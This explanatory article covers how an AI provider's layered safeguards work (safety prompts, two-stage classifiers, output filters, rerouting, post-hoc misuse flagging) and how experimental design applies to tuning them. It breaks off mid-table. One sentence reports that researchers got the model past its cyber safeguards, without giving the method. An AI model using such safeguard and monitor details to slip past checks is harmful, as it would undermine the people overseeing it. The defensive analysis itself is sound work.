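# Tuning Several Interacting Safeguards in a Live AI System

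## Adjustable safeguards and what it means for them to interact

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually add safeguards around the model rather than relying on it alone to refuse harmful requests. These safeguards include a safety prompt that instructs the model, filters that check what users send and what the model writes, and rules that pass risky requests to a different model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models available through an API (an interface for other companies' software) come with some built-in protection, such as content filters or prompt rewriting. It also describes a growing view that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model.

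Each safeguard has settings that its operator can adjust, such as the wording of the prompt or the strictness of a filter. A configuration is one choice of values for all the settings. Operators keep revising their configurations because attackers find new ways around a filter and legitimate users complain when it blocks them. The simplest procedure is one-at-a-time tuning, in which the operator changes a single setting, keeps the change if results improve, and then moves on to the next. But a filter's effect may depend on the wording of the prompt and on which other filters are running, so a result from one month may no longer hold after somebody changes another setting.

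### One request through Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic described its safeguards in some detail and then announced several changes to them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use, but with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Newer versions have followed, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two levels of protection.

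Suppose a programmer uploads some source code and asks Fable 5 to look for security holes in it.

The first safeguard is the safety prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message, usually inside a longer system prompt. Operators adjust it by changing its wording. Anthropic found in tests before release that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Changes to the claude.ai app's system prompt largely dealt with the problem while the company worked on a remedy in training. Prompts are quick to change, but Google Cloud, whose documentation for the Gemini models describes a similar set of layers, warns that a model may not follow its instructions and that determined attackers may get around them. It advises developers who want safe content to use filters as well as instructions.

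The next safeguard is the input filter. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests in restricted areas. The one for cybersecurity has two stages. A probe, which reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. The results from both stages together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. The operator can adjust the score at which the probe passes a conversation on, the score at which the second stage blocks it, and the examples and written rules used to train both. The stages already depend on each other, because a stricter second stage can't stop an attack that the probe never passes on.

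According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filter checks everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so an uploaded file can trigger a block even when the programmer's question is harmless.

If the request passes the filter, the model may still refuse it. Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and no setting controls this tendency, though the operator can shift it by further training or indirectly through the prompt. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a filter's refusal as a response with a machine-readable label and the model's own refusal as ordinary text, so an operator who counts only the labels will undercount refusals.

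The output filter runs while the model writes and can cut an answer off midway. Safeguards can still intervene late in a task. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns of work. Google Cloud's adjustable filters check only responses, not prompts. For each category of harm, developers choose whether to block content when the probability or severity of harm is low or above, medium or above, or only high. They cannot adjust Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and the recitation of copyrighted text.

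What happens to a request after a filter fires is also a setting. Anthropic's apps at first sent Fable 5's blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified the user. Biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Users can turn this switching off, while developers who use the API get a plain refusal unless they turn rerouting on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can accept the replacement that Anthropic recommends for each category of request or name up to three models to try in order. After a conversation has been rerouted, the API can send later turns to the replacement for about an hour without running Fable 5. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

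Some safeguards act after the response has been sent. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a short instruction after each response, telling the model to assess the conversation it has just had and give it a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would see 10,000 false alarms daily.

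### What a threshold trades

Many filters give each request or answer a score, and the system blocks, reviews or reroutes whatever scores at or above a threshold. Two error rates describe the result. The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that receive an answer. The benign refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses or blocks.

Suppose a hypothetical filter scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks those at or above a threshold, and the model behind it answers everything it receives. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 700 score 80 or more and 900 score 50 or more. Out of 100,000 legitimate requests, 500 score 80 or more and 4,000 score 50 or more. With the threshold at 80, the harmful-answer rate is 30% and the benign refusal rate is 0.5%. Lowering the threshold to 50 blocks 200 more harmful requests and 3,500 more legitimate ones, which reduces the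 harmful-answer rate to 10% and raises the benign refusal rate to 4%. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Moving the threshold can't improve both rates, because it changes only the cut-off and not how the filter ranks requests.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through, and says that Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier launch. At the launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks and counts sessions rather than requests, so it doesn't measure how often benign requests were refused.

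The margin also makes the error rates depend on how the operator labels requests. In a later account of the cyber filter, Anthropic divided requests into four categories. The filter should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. It should allow benign work, such as debugging. Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, fall in between, and Anthropic allows many of them but blocks a large fraction. The programmer's request is probably a low-risk dual use. Blocking it raises the benign refusal rate if the operator labels it legitimate, and answering it raises the harmful-answer rate if the operator labels it harmful.

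Operators can also replace the filter instead of moving its threshold. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also used retraining to loosen its biology filter, which blocked almost all biology queries when Fable 5 launched. It rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it in August, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related reroutings by about 85% in the company's tests. Retraining can lower both error rates at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. It is harder to tell whether retraining did so here, because Anthropic checked that the new filter still "generally" triggered on harmful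 and dual-use research but gave no comparable figure.

A policy change can also lower the measured error. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let the model search for vulnerabilities. Anyone comparing the two versions would have to score both against the same labels before crediting the filter with the whole improvement.

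### Main effects and interactions

With more than one safeguard running, the effect of a setting is no longer a single number. Imagine two filters, A and B, and measure the harmful-answer rate in all four configurations:

| | Filter B off | Filter B on |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter A off** | 100% | 20% |
| **Filter A on** | 20% | 4% |

Without filters A and B, the model answers every harmful request. Either filter alone lowers the share it answers to 20%, and both together lower it to 4%. Filter B therefore lowers the share by 80 percentage points on its own and by 16 when filter A is already on.

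Statisticians call an adjustable feature such as filter B a factor, and its possible values, here off and on, its levels. A factor's main effect is the change it makes, averaged over the levels of the other factors. Filter B produces a reduction of 80 points alone and 16 points when added to filter A, so its main effect is a reduction of 48 points. An operator who knew only the main effect would expect too little from filter B alone and too much from adding it to filter A.

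The interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect changes when the other factor changes. Here it is 80 − 16 = 64 points. It can also be calculated directly from the four cells, as 100 − 20 − 20 + 4, and is the same whichever filter one starts from. Many statistics textbooks halve this difference to make it comparable with the main effect. If the interaction were zero, filter B would remove as many points with filter A as without it.

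Fable 5's own settings provide a more realistic example. Suppose Anthropic lowers a filter's threshold, so that it catches more legitimate requests. Each additional block is a refusal for users who have turned model switching off, but Opus will usually answer instead for users who have left it on. If an answer from Opus counts as an answer, the threshold has a large effect on the benign refusal rate when switching is off and a small effect when it is on, which is an interaction between threshold and rerouting. If the operator counts every switch as a refusal, the figures will not show this interaction.

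### The scale comes first

The same two filters do not interact when we measure their effects by ratio. Filter B alone cuts the harmful-answer rate from 100% to 20%, and with filter A on, it cuts the rate from 20% to 4%. In both cases, the rate falls to a fifth of what it was.

Both descriptions are correct. The ratio version can be understood as two filters that each miss one harmful request in five, independently of each other, so both miss one in twenty-five. If the two filters missed exactly the same requests, 20% of harmful requests would still get through with both on, and filter B would add nothing to filter A on either scale. Experiments are needed to find out how much the misses of real filters overlap.

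Measuring effects in percentage points makes some interaction between strong filters unavoidable. For the interaction in the table to be zero, filter B would have to remove 80 points from a rate of 20%, leaving minus 60%, and no rate can fall below zero. An interaction measured in points may therefore mean only that both filters work well and each leaves the other little to catch.

The interaction is much smaller for benign refusals. Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate requests, again independently, and nothing else refuses them. Together the filters block 5.91%. The second filter adds 3 points on its own and 2.91 when the first is already running. The interaction is therefore 0.09 points, compared with 64 for the other error rate, even though the filters are independent in both cases.

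The answer changes again when the effect is measured in odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses this scale. If the model itself refuses one in ten harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers becomes 90% with no filter, 18% with either filter alone and 3.6% with both. Each filter still cuts the rate to a fifth, whether or not the other is on. But filter B divides the odds of a harmful answer by 41 when filter A is off and by about 6 when it is on. An analyst who uses a software package's default scale may therefore report a strong interaction where a colleague with the same data reports none.

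The operator therefore has to choose the scale before asking whether safeguards interact, and the choice should follow from the decision at hand. Ratios are more useful for learning whether two filters share blind spots, but an operator deciding whether to switch on filter B needs counts. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, filter B prevents 800 harmful answers on its own but only 160 more when filter A is also running, while it turns away about the same number of legitimate users either way. An operator might well accept turning those users away to prevent 800 harmful answers but not to prevent 160, in which case the right setting for filter B depends on filter A, regardless of the ratios.

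### Four views and three questions

There are four main views on how to tune such a system. The first is that operators should change one setting at a time, so that each result is easy to interpret and each change is easy to undo. The second is that they should run factorial experiments, which vary several settings together and test the combinations, because testing one setting alone cannot reveal an interaction. The third is that each team should run its own A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users or requests to two versions during the same period. The teams would run all these tests at once, on the expectation that strong interactions are rare. The fourth is that an algorithm should search all the settings together, choosing each new configuration based on the results so far.

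They disagree about how strongly real safeguards interact, measured on a scale that matters to the operator. They also disagree about whether anyone can compare this week's results with last week's while the mix of users, requests and attacks keeps changing, and about whether a live test can detect very rare harms without causing them.

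## The case for changing one setting at a time

An operator who changes only one setting knows what caused the result. Suppose someone lowers the threshold of a cyber filter on Monday, changes nothing else, and complaints from programmers double on Tuesday. The threshold is the most likely cause, restoring the old value takes minutes, and one line is enough to record what happened. Releases that bundle several changes are harder to interpret. In Fable 5.1, for example, a policy change accounted for an unknown part of the drop in false positives.

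Scientists long regarded changing one factor at a time as the proper way to experiment. In 1926 John Russell, who ran the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, wrote that "only one question should be asked at a time" (quoted in Frey, 2008, *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*). Ronald Fisher, a statistician on Russell's staff, argued for varying many factors together, and his factorial experiments became the standard. A 1994 textbook described the "final demise" of the one-at-a-time method.

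Frey, a mechanical engineer at MIT, began to doubt this verdict while working with a maker of farm equipment whose newest tractor had serious reliability problems. As he recounts in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 18* (2008), the company listed about 30 planned experiments but could produce reports on only five. Test equipment had broken down, plans had changed, or engineers had found an acceptable answer early and moved on. A half-finished factorial experiment is hard to interpret because its conclusions depend on the balance of the full set of trials. Someone who changes one setting at a time can stop after any trial and keep the best configuration found so far. Operators of AI safeguards face similar interruptions, since a newly discovered attack can force a change mid-experiment.

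Single changes also make mistakes easier to notice. Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*, gave 54 engineers a computer simulation of a small catapult with seven settings and asked them to land the ball as near as possible to a target. The researchers had secretly swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms. Of the 27 engineers who changed one setting at a time, 14 identified the faulty setting in an interview afterwards, compared with one of the 27 who used a fractional factorial experiment, which tests a chosen subset of all the combinations. Any two trials in that subset differed in four of the seven settings, so the engineers could hardly predict which result should be higher and had little basis for noticing a wrong one.

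The study covered one simulation, one mistake and one organisation's engineers, but its reasoning also applies to a filter. If an operator makes a filter stricter, changes nothing else and sees more harmful answers, something is probably broken. If three other settings changed at the same time, the increase might not seem odd to anyone.

### The adaptive plan, step by step

*A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, 2003) studies an adaptive version of the method. The experimenter measures a baseline configuration, then changes one setting and holds the others fixed. If the result is the best so far, the experimenter keeps the change. Otherwise, the experimenter restores the old value. The experimenter then moves to the next setting and stops after testing every setting.

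Their example has seven settings, A to G, each with levels 1 and 2. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Trial | Change tried | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (all settings at level 1) | 6.5 | Baseline |
| 2 | A to level 2 | 7.5 | Keep |
| 3 | B to level 2 | 6.7 | Undo |
| 4 | C to level 2 | 6.9 | Undo |
| 5 | D to level 2 | 10.1 | Keep |
| 6 | E to level 2 | 9.8 | Undo |
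| 7 | F to level 2 | 10.0 | Undo |
| 8 | G to level 2 | 9.9 | Undo |

Trial 4 scores 6.9, below the best score so far of 7.5, so the experimenter returns C to level 1. The score is higher than the previous trial's 6.7, but the experimenter had already rejected that configuration. The plan ends after eight trials with A and D at level 2 and a score of 10.1. Testing every combination of seven two-level settings would take 128 trials. In general, changing one setting at a time takes n(k − 1) + 1 trials for n settings with k levels each.

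The plan tests B and C only while D is at level 1. B might help when D is at level 2, but the plan never retests it there. The last three decisions also rest on differences of only 0.1 to 0.3. If repeated measurements of one configuration varied by much more than that, these decisions would be little better than chance.

### Results on published experiments

To find out how much these weaknesses matter, Frey and colleagues collected 27 published engineering experiments that had tested every combination of their settings. The experiments reported 66 responses in total, such as the roughness of a machined part or the brightness of recycled paper. Because every combination had been measured, a computer could simulate any method by looking up the results it would have obtained.

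The rival method was the orthogonal array, here the smallest fractional factorial experiment that could include all the settings. It tests each level of each setting equally often, and for each setting the analyst picks the level with the better average. Both methods had the same number of trials. For each response, the computer ran both methods 1,000 times at each of 11 amounts of random error. Each one-at-a-time run started from a random configuration and changed the settings in random order. A method scored 0% if it ended at the average of all configurations and 100% if it found the best one.

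Which method did better depended on two quantities, interaction strength and error strength. Interaction strength is the share of the variation between configurations that main effects can't explain. Frey and colleagues called it mild below 0.1, moderate up to 0.25, strong up to 0.5 and dominant above that. Measured in percentage points, the two filters with harmful-answer rates of 100%, 20%, 20% and 4% across their four configurations would score 0.18, which is moderate. Error strength is the random scatter of a single measurement divided by the spread of the true results across configurations, so at an error strength of 1 the scatter equals the spread.

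Each cell in the table shows the average share of the possible improvement that the adaptive plan achieved, followed by the same figure for the array.

| Interactions | No error | Error strength 0.5 | Error strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100% / 99% | 89% / 92% | 69% / 75% |
| Moderate | 96% / 90% | 83% / 84% | 64% / 70% |
| Strong | 86% / 67% | 72% / 64% | 56% / 50% |
| Dominant | 80% / 39% | 70% / 35% | 59% / 35% |

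Frey and colleagues conclude that the adaptive plan tends to gain more than the array when either random error is less than a quarter of the effects or interactions make up more than a quarter of them. The array does better when the measurements are noisy and the settings act almost independently, but only by about six points.

The 80% figure is probably somewhat too high. When an experiment had measured each combination only once, Frey and colleagues counted all the variation that main effects couldn't explain as interaction, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the interactions. Some of that variation must have been measurement error. A replay repeats the same error every time it uses a combination, so the adaptive plan can choose a setting because of a favorable error and keep the apparent gain. On a real machine, that gain would disappear at the next measurement.

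### Profiting from interactions without measuring them

Changing one setting at a time does best relative to the array on systems where settings interact most, even though it cannot measure interactions. One of the 27 experiments, on a process that sprays a ceramic coating onto a part by repeated detonations, shows how this can happen. The aim was to make the coating less porous. Averaged over all 16 combinations of the four settings, porosity was 4.7% at two detonations a second and 6.3% at four. Using the array therefore always led to two detonations a second, and to a final porosity of about 2.15%.

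But with the other three settings at their best values, raising the frequency from two to four lowered porosity from 2.13% to 1.02%, the best result. The adaptive plan often tested frequency after setting the others well, and in those cases it kept the higher value. Without random error, it achieved 90% of the possible improvement on average, against 75% for the array. As error grew, the plan's share fell to 52% while the array's barely changed. The two were equal at an error strength of about 0.6.

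Changing one setting measures its main effect plus its interactions with the current values of all the other settings. The experimenter can't tell these apart, but doesn't need to in order to choose the better level. Frey's slides express this in a mathematical model that he published with Hungjen Wang in 2006. Each setting's level is written as −1 or +1, and the result is the sum of main effects, two-way interactions and random error. Each main effect is a coefficient times one setting's level, and each interaction is a coefficient times the product of two settings' levels. The coefficients vary randomly around zero, with standard deviation M for main effects and I for interactions, and the error has standard deviation E.

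Moving the first setting from −1 to +1 changes the result by twice the sum of its main effect and its interactions, each taken with the sign that the other settings currently give it. The plan keeps whichever level makes this sum favourable. Every interaction in the sum pulls the decision slightly its own way, so each is more likely than not to end up working in the experimenter's favour. For the first two of n settings, the probability that their interaction does so is

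½ + (1/π) × arctan( I / √(M² + (n − 2)I² + E²/2) ).

With no interactions, this probability is one half, the same as chance. With seven settings, no error and interactions as large as main effects, it is 62%. The increase is modest because every other term in the sum also affects the decision. If the interaction is the largest in the system, the probability can reach about 80%. It also rises as the plan proceeds, because more of the other settings already have their final values. According to Frey, these small advantages add up to around 80% of the achievable benefit.

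The array has no such protection. In the standard eight-trial array for seven settings, an interaction between F and G produces the same pattern of results as a change in A. If that interaction is strong, the analyst may attribute its effect to A and choose A's worse level. The analyst may also recommend a combination that nobody has run. The adaptive plan always ends at a configuration that the experimenter has measured, which is a considerable advantage when that configuration is about to protect a public service.

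### How large an effect must be

Daniel (1973), a statistician who worked on industrial experiments, considered one-at-a-time experiments economical when the expected main effects are large compared with random error, and advised using them when those effects are about four times the error. He warned that interactions could bias the estimates. Foster (2009), in *Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation*, attributes this margin to concerns that interactions would go unmeasured and that conditions would drift during the experiment.

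A comparison is less likely to get an effect's direction wrong when the effect is large relative to the measurement error. If an operator measures the old and new configurations once each, the difference between them has 1.4 times the random error of a single measurement. The measured difference will then point the wrong way about once in 400 comparisons when the true effect is four times the single-measurement error, and about once in four when the effect is only as large as that error. Factorial experiments can work with smaller effects because they use every trial to estimate every effect.

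Frey and colleagues noted that nobody had tested Daniel's rule, but their limit agrees with it in one simple case. With four settings of equal effect and no interactions, the spread of the true results equals one setting's effect, so an effect four times the error gives an error strength of 0.25.

Frey later argued that Daniel had been too strict. He told his class that interactions are typically about a quarter the size of main effects. At that size, the adaptive plan in the 2006 model beats the array whenever random error is smaller than the main effects. But this only shows which method is better, and an operator using the better of two noisy methods can still make many wrong decisions.

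Noise also harms the adaptive plan because each new result has to beat the best one so far, and the best of several noisy results is often partly luck. A lucky score in the second trial can lead the experimenter to reject real improvements in every later trial. Measuring the current configuration again before each comparison removes most of this problem but nearly doubles the number of trials.

### How the plan gets stuck

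Even perfect measurements can't rescue the plan from one kind of failure. Suppose an operator gives each configuration a single score that rewards helpful answers and penalises harmful ones. The operator is considering a less cautious safety prompt and a stricter output filter. These scores are invented:

| | Current filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Current prompt** | 70 | 64 |
| **Less cautious prompt** | 66 | 80 |

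The new prompt alone lowers the score from 70 to 66, because more harmful answers reach users. The stricter filter alone lowers it to 64, because the existing, cautious prompt already prevents most harmful answers and the filter mainly blocks good ones. Together they raise it to 80, because the filter catches the harmful answers that the new prompt lets through. An operator who tries one change at a time rejects both and stays at 70.

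In the prompt and filter example, trying the changes in the other order doesn't help, and neither does going through the settings again, because any single change from 70 makes the result worse. In the coating data, by contrast, an experimenter who kept cycling through the four settings would reach the best porosity from any starting point, so a poor result meant only that the experimenter had stopped too soon.

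This kind of trap requires a large interaction. Here the interaction is 80 − 66 − 64 + 70 = 20 points and accounts for 66% of the variation among the four scores, which puts it well into the dominant category. With only two settings, the trap can arise only if the interaction accounts for more than a third of the variation. Two filters that only overlap in what they catch won't produce a trap if the operator looks only at the harmful-answer rate, because switching on either filter never raises that rate.

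Defenders of the method can reply that its average results already include traps of this kind, but those results come from runs that started at random. When interactions were dominant, the adaptive plan still achieved 80% of the possible improvement in those runs, twice as much as an array of the same size. In the prompt and filter example, a plan with a random start and a random order would reach 80 half the time. A live operator starts from the current configuration, and if earlier one-at-a-time tuning produced it, there may well be no single change that improves it.

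Frey found that the starting point matters much more than the order of the settings. In a study of sheet-metal forming, he assumed that engineers could guess the better level of each setting 75% of the time. Starting from their guesses, the adaptive plan beat the array at every level of error. Safeguard teams presumably have useful hunches too, but good hunches about each setting separately lead to 70 here.

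Another remedy is to run the plan several times from different starting points and combine the results, as Sudarsanam and Frey (2011) propose. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Frey reports that four such runs on seven settings did better than a single fractional factorial experiment with the same total of 32 trials. This result addresses an objection from engineers, who said they rarely used the smallest arrays anyway. But on a live service, a different starting point may expose real users to a configuration that the team expects to be worse. A precaution that needs fewer trials is to test a few pairs of changes that someone has reason to think interact. One extra trial would have found the 80, although seven settings give 21 pairs to choose from.

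The headline figures for the method come from a narrow set of tests. None of the 27 experiments had more than six settings, and Frey and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to larger systems. Fable 5's prompt, filters and rerouting rules have at least seven settings between them. The 2003 comparison also covered only the smallest arrays, where experimenters are most likely to mistake an interaction for a main effect. Larger designs can separate the two, but they need more trials.

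Engineers also learn less from the adaptive plan about why a configuration works. Frey accepts this and recommends factorial experiments when the results are valuable mainly for reuse. He doubts that engineers often reuse results. When his group searched Ford's database of past experiments and telephoned the people responsible about unclear entries, almost all of them said nobody had called before. An AI company that releases a new model every few months might have more use for such knowledge, if the old results still apply to the new model.

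### Is live safeguard data precise enough?

The case for one-at-a-time tuning is strongest when random error is small. In live data, random error is much larger for one of the two error rates than for the other. Suppose a service collects 100,000 legitimate requests under each configuration and wrongly refuses 4% of them. Sampling error is then about 0.06 percentage points. If a new threshold cuts the rate to 3.5%, the change is about eight times the sampling error, twice the margin Daniel wanted.

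Harmful requests are much scarcer, and someone has to identify them. With 1,000 of them under each configuration and a harmful-answer rate of 10%, sampling error is about 0.95 percentage points. If the new threshold raises the rate to 11%, the comparison will wrongly show a decrease nearly one time in four. Meeting Daniel's margin would take about 14,400 harmful requests per configuration. Even that figure assumes the requests are independent, which they are not if one attacker sends hundreds of variations on the same prompt.

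Slow results add to the problem, because in the adaptive plan each result determines the next trial. Frey concedes that they favour factorial experiments, which can run all their trials in parallel. Refusals show up in the logs at once, but harmful answers may go undetected until a human reviews them, and the mix of traffic may have changed by then.

Some effects are large enough to see without a sophisticated experimental design, such as the effect of retraining on the number of biology requests that Fable 5 rerouted. Operators can also avoid much of the noise by replaying a stored set of requests. Frey and colleagues treat deterministic computer simulations as having no random error, and a fixed filter that receives the same text twice will normally give it the same score. Replay therefore lets the operator compare thresholds under the conditions that best suit the adaptive plan. The threshold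 that performs best in replay may still do worse on live traffic if the stored requests no longer resemble it, and a model's own answers can vary from one run to the next.

The unequal precision of the two rates is especially dangerous for operators who tune on live data one step at a time. Raising the threshold a little visibly reduces wrongful refusals, while the increase in harmful answers is too small to distinguish from noise. An operator who treats that increase as zero will keep the change, and will keep the next one for the same reason. After five such steps of one percentage point each, the harmful-answer rate has risen from 10% to 15%, although no single comparison clearly showed an increase. Comparing the latest configuration with the original, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would make the accumulated change much easier to detect.

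## The case for testing combinations in a factorial experiment

Russell advised asking only one question at a time. That same year, his own statistician, Fisher (1926), called this view "wholly mistaken" in *The arrangement of field experiments*. Fisher wrote that nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire" and often won't answer a single question "until some other topic has been discussed". He meant that the effect of one factor may stay hidden until the experimenter changes another.

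Speed (1990) notes in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* that in 1926 Fisher could not yet point to one successful experiment of this kind. By 1935, when Fisher published *The Design of Experiments*, agricultural research organisations in many countries were using his methods.

Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, identify four reasons in Fisher's work for running factorial experiments. These experiments reveal interactions, and they measure each effect as precisely as if the experimenter had used every observation to study that effect alone. Their conclusions also hold over a wider range of conditions, which Fisher in 1926 considered the most important reason. Finally, the experimenter can add minor questions without collecting more data.

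The wider range matters to anyone who keeps adjusting safeguards. An experiment that tests a new filter threshold with two safety prompts, rather than only the current one, shows whether the threshold's effect holds after at least one change of wording. Fisher also thought that experimenters usually have no grounds for assuming that factors act independently. He wrote that they should treat changes to any complicated machine or industrial process as potentially interacting. The same advice applies to a chain of prompts, filters and rerouting rules.

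### Using every observation for every effect

Suppose an operator can collect N observations to test k settings, each with two levels. Each observation, such as one graded answer, has variance σ², a measure of random scatter. The average of n independent observations has variance σ²/n. The variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances.

A plan of single changes needs k + 1 groups, one for the baseline and one for each change. Each group gets N/(k + 1) observations, so its average has variance (k + 1)σ²/N. The estimated effect of a setting is the difference between its group and the baseline, with variance

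2(k + 1)σ²/N.

A full factorial experiment spreads the same N observations evenly over all 2ᵏ configurations. Half of them have any given setting at its low level and half at its high level, and each half contains the same mix of the other settings. The main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 observations, with variance

2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N.

The factorial experiment estimates each effect with a variance of 4σ²/N, regardless of the number of settings. With seven settings, changing one at a time gives a variance of 16σ²/N, so it needs four times as much data to match the factorial experiment. A larger baseline group helps a little, because every comparison uses it, but even the best split of the data only lowers the variance to about 13σ²/N. Measuring the current configuration again before each change raises the variance to 28σ²/N.

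Gunter (2018), in *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility*, compares two plans of eight runs each to show why a factorial design yields more information. In his example, a laboratory wants to know whether the batch of a chemical affects its results. The plan that changes one factor at a time contains two pairs of runs that differ only in the batch, and each pair is a small experiment on the batch's effect. The factorial plan contains four such pairs, at different temperatures and with or without the molecule under study.

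Walwyn and colleagues describe ISIS-2, a factorial trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Each patient received aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither, so the researchers could use data from every patient to estimate the main effect of each drug. But they wanted to know the effect of each drug on its own, which equals the main effect only if the drugs don't interact.

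In 1935, the statistician Jerzy Neyman objected to factorial experiments on the grounds that an experimenter often wants a setting's effect under specific conditions, not its average over many. For example, an operator may want to know what a new threshold would do with every other setting left as it is. To estimate that from a factorial experiment without assuming that interactions are absent, the operator has to add the threshold's interactions to its main effect, and each interaction adds its own error. With seven settings and only two-way interactions, the variance of the estimate is 28σ²/N, compared with 16σ²/N from changing one setting at a time.

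Factorial experiments therefore estimate average effects more precisely, while single changes give more precise estimates of effects at the current configuration. But estimates for the current configuration are of limited use to someone who is about to change several settings. The factorial experiment estimates the threshold's effect equally well for all 64 combinations of the other six settings. Frank Yates, Fisher's colleague at Rothamsted, criticised experimenters who vary one factor and guess the best levels of the others.

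### How single changes mislead

Low precision can be cured with more data, but a plan of single changes can also give a wrong answer that no amount of data will correct. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give an example from the methods that BMW used to check a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. Engineers want to know what affects the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle partly blocking the lane. They consider the vehicle's sideways position (x₁), its angle (x₂), the car's own speed (x₃) and rain (x₄), and write each factor's low level as −1 and its high level as +1. Werling and colleagues generated artificial results from the equation

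y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃,

plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. Rain has no effect.

The engineers first measure a baseline with all four factors at −1, then raise each factor in turn, with 20 runs per group and 100 in total. They conclude that x₁ and x₃ matter and that x₂ probably doesn't. The equation shows why they miss x₂. When x₃ is −1, the last term becomes +2x₂ and exactly cancels the −2x₂ before it. These are the values of y without random error, with x₁ at −1:

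| | x₃ = −1 | x₃ = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₂ = −1** | −1 | 9 |
| **x₂ = +1** | −1 | 1 |

Raising x₂ changes nothing in the left column and lowers y by 8 in the right one, so its main effect is the average, −4. Changing one setting at a time tests x₂ only in the left column, so more runs would just confirm more precisely that it has no effect there. This plan also overstates the effect of x₃, which raises y by 10 from the baseline but by only 2 when x₂ is high.

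The engineers then test all 16 combinations six times each, for 96 runs in total. This time they find the effects of x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the interaction between x₂ and x₃. The margins of error are also about a third narrower, close to the 35% reduction the variance formulas predict.

An adaptive plan designed to reach a high y would avoid the mistake if it happened to raise x₃ before testing x₂. If it tested x₂ first, there would be no real difference between the levels of x₂, and random error would determine which one it kept. It would then finish at either 11 or 3.

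Something similar could easily happen with safeguards. Suppose an input filter's threshold is so high that the filter almost never fires. An operator who tests the rerouting rule at that threshold will find it makes no difference, because there is hardly anything to reroute. If a colleague later lowers the threshold, the rule will suddenly affect thousands of users.

Real data can also behave like the equation Werling and colleagues chose to make the point. Walwyn and colleagues reanalyse a trial of text messages for people trying to stop smoking. Some messages aimed to improve smokers' capability to quit, and others aimed to improve their opportunity. Among the 1,310 smokers in the analysis, 41% of those who received neither kind were not smoking a month later, compared with 43% of those who received either kind alone and 31% of those who received both. Someone who tested each kind separately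 against no messages might well have adopted both, which was the worst of the four options. The two-point gains were well within random error, but the twelve-point drop from one kind to both was about three times its standard error.

### Eight configurations for four safeguards

The number of combinations doubles with each added two-level setting. Each extra combination needs another plot of land on a farm, but it doesn't have to use more traffic on a live service, because the variance of an estimated main effect depends on the total number of observations and not on how many combinations they are split among. Engineers still have to build each combination, check that it works and decide whether it is safe to show to users.

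A fractional factorial experiment reduces this work. In an example with four settings, a plus sign stands for the more permissive level of each setting and a minus sign for its current value. For the safety prompt (A), plus means a less cautious wording. For the input threshold (B) and the output threshold (C), it means the filter blocks only at a higher score. For rerouting (D), it means sending blocked requests to another model instead of refusing them.

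The operator writes down all eight combinations of A, B and C, then sets D in each one to the product of the three signs, written D = ABC. The last two columns show the products needed to calculate two of the interactions.

| Configuration | Prompt (A) | Input threshold (B) | Output threshold (C) | Rerouting (D) | A × B | C × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
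| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
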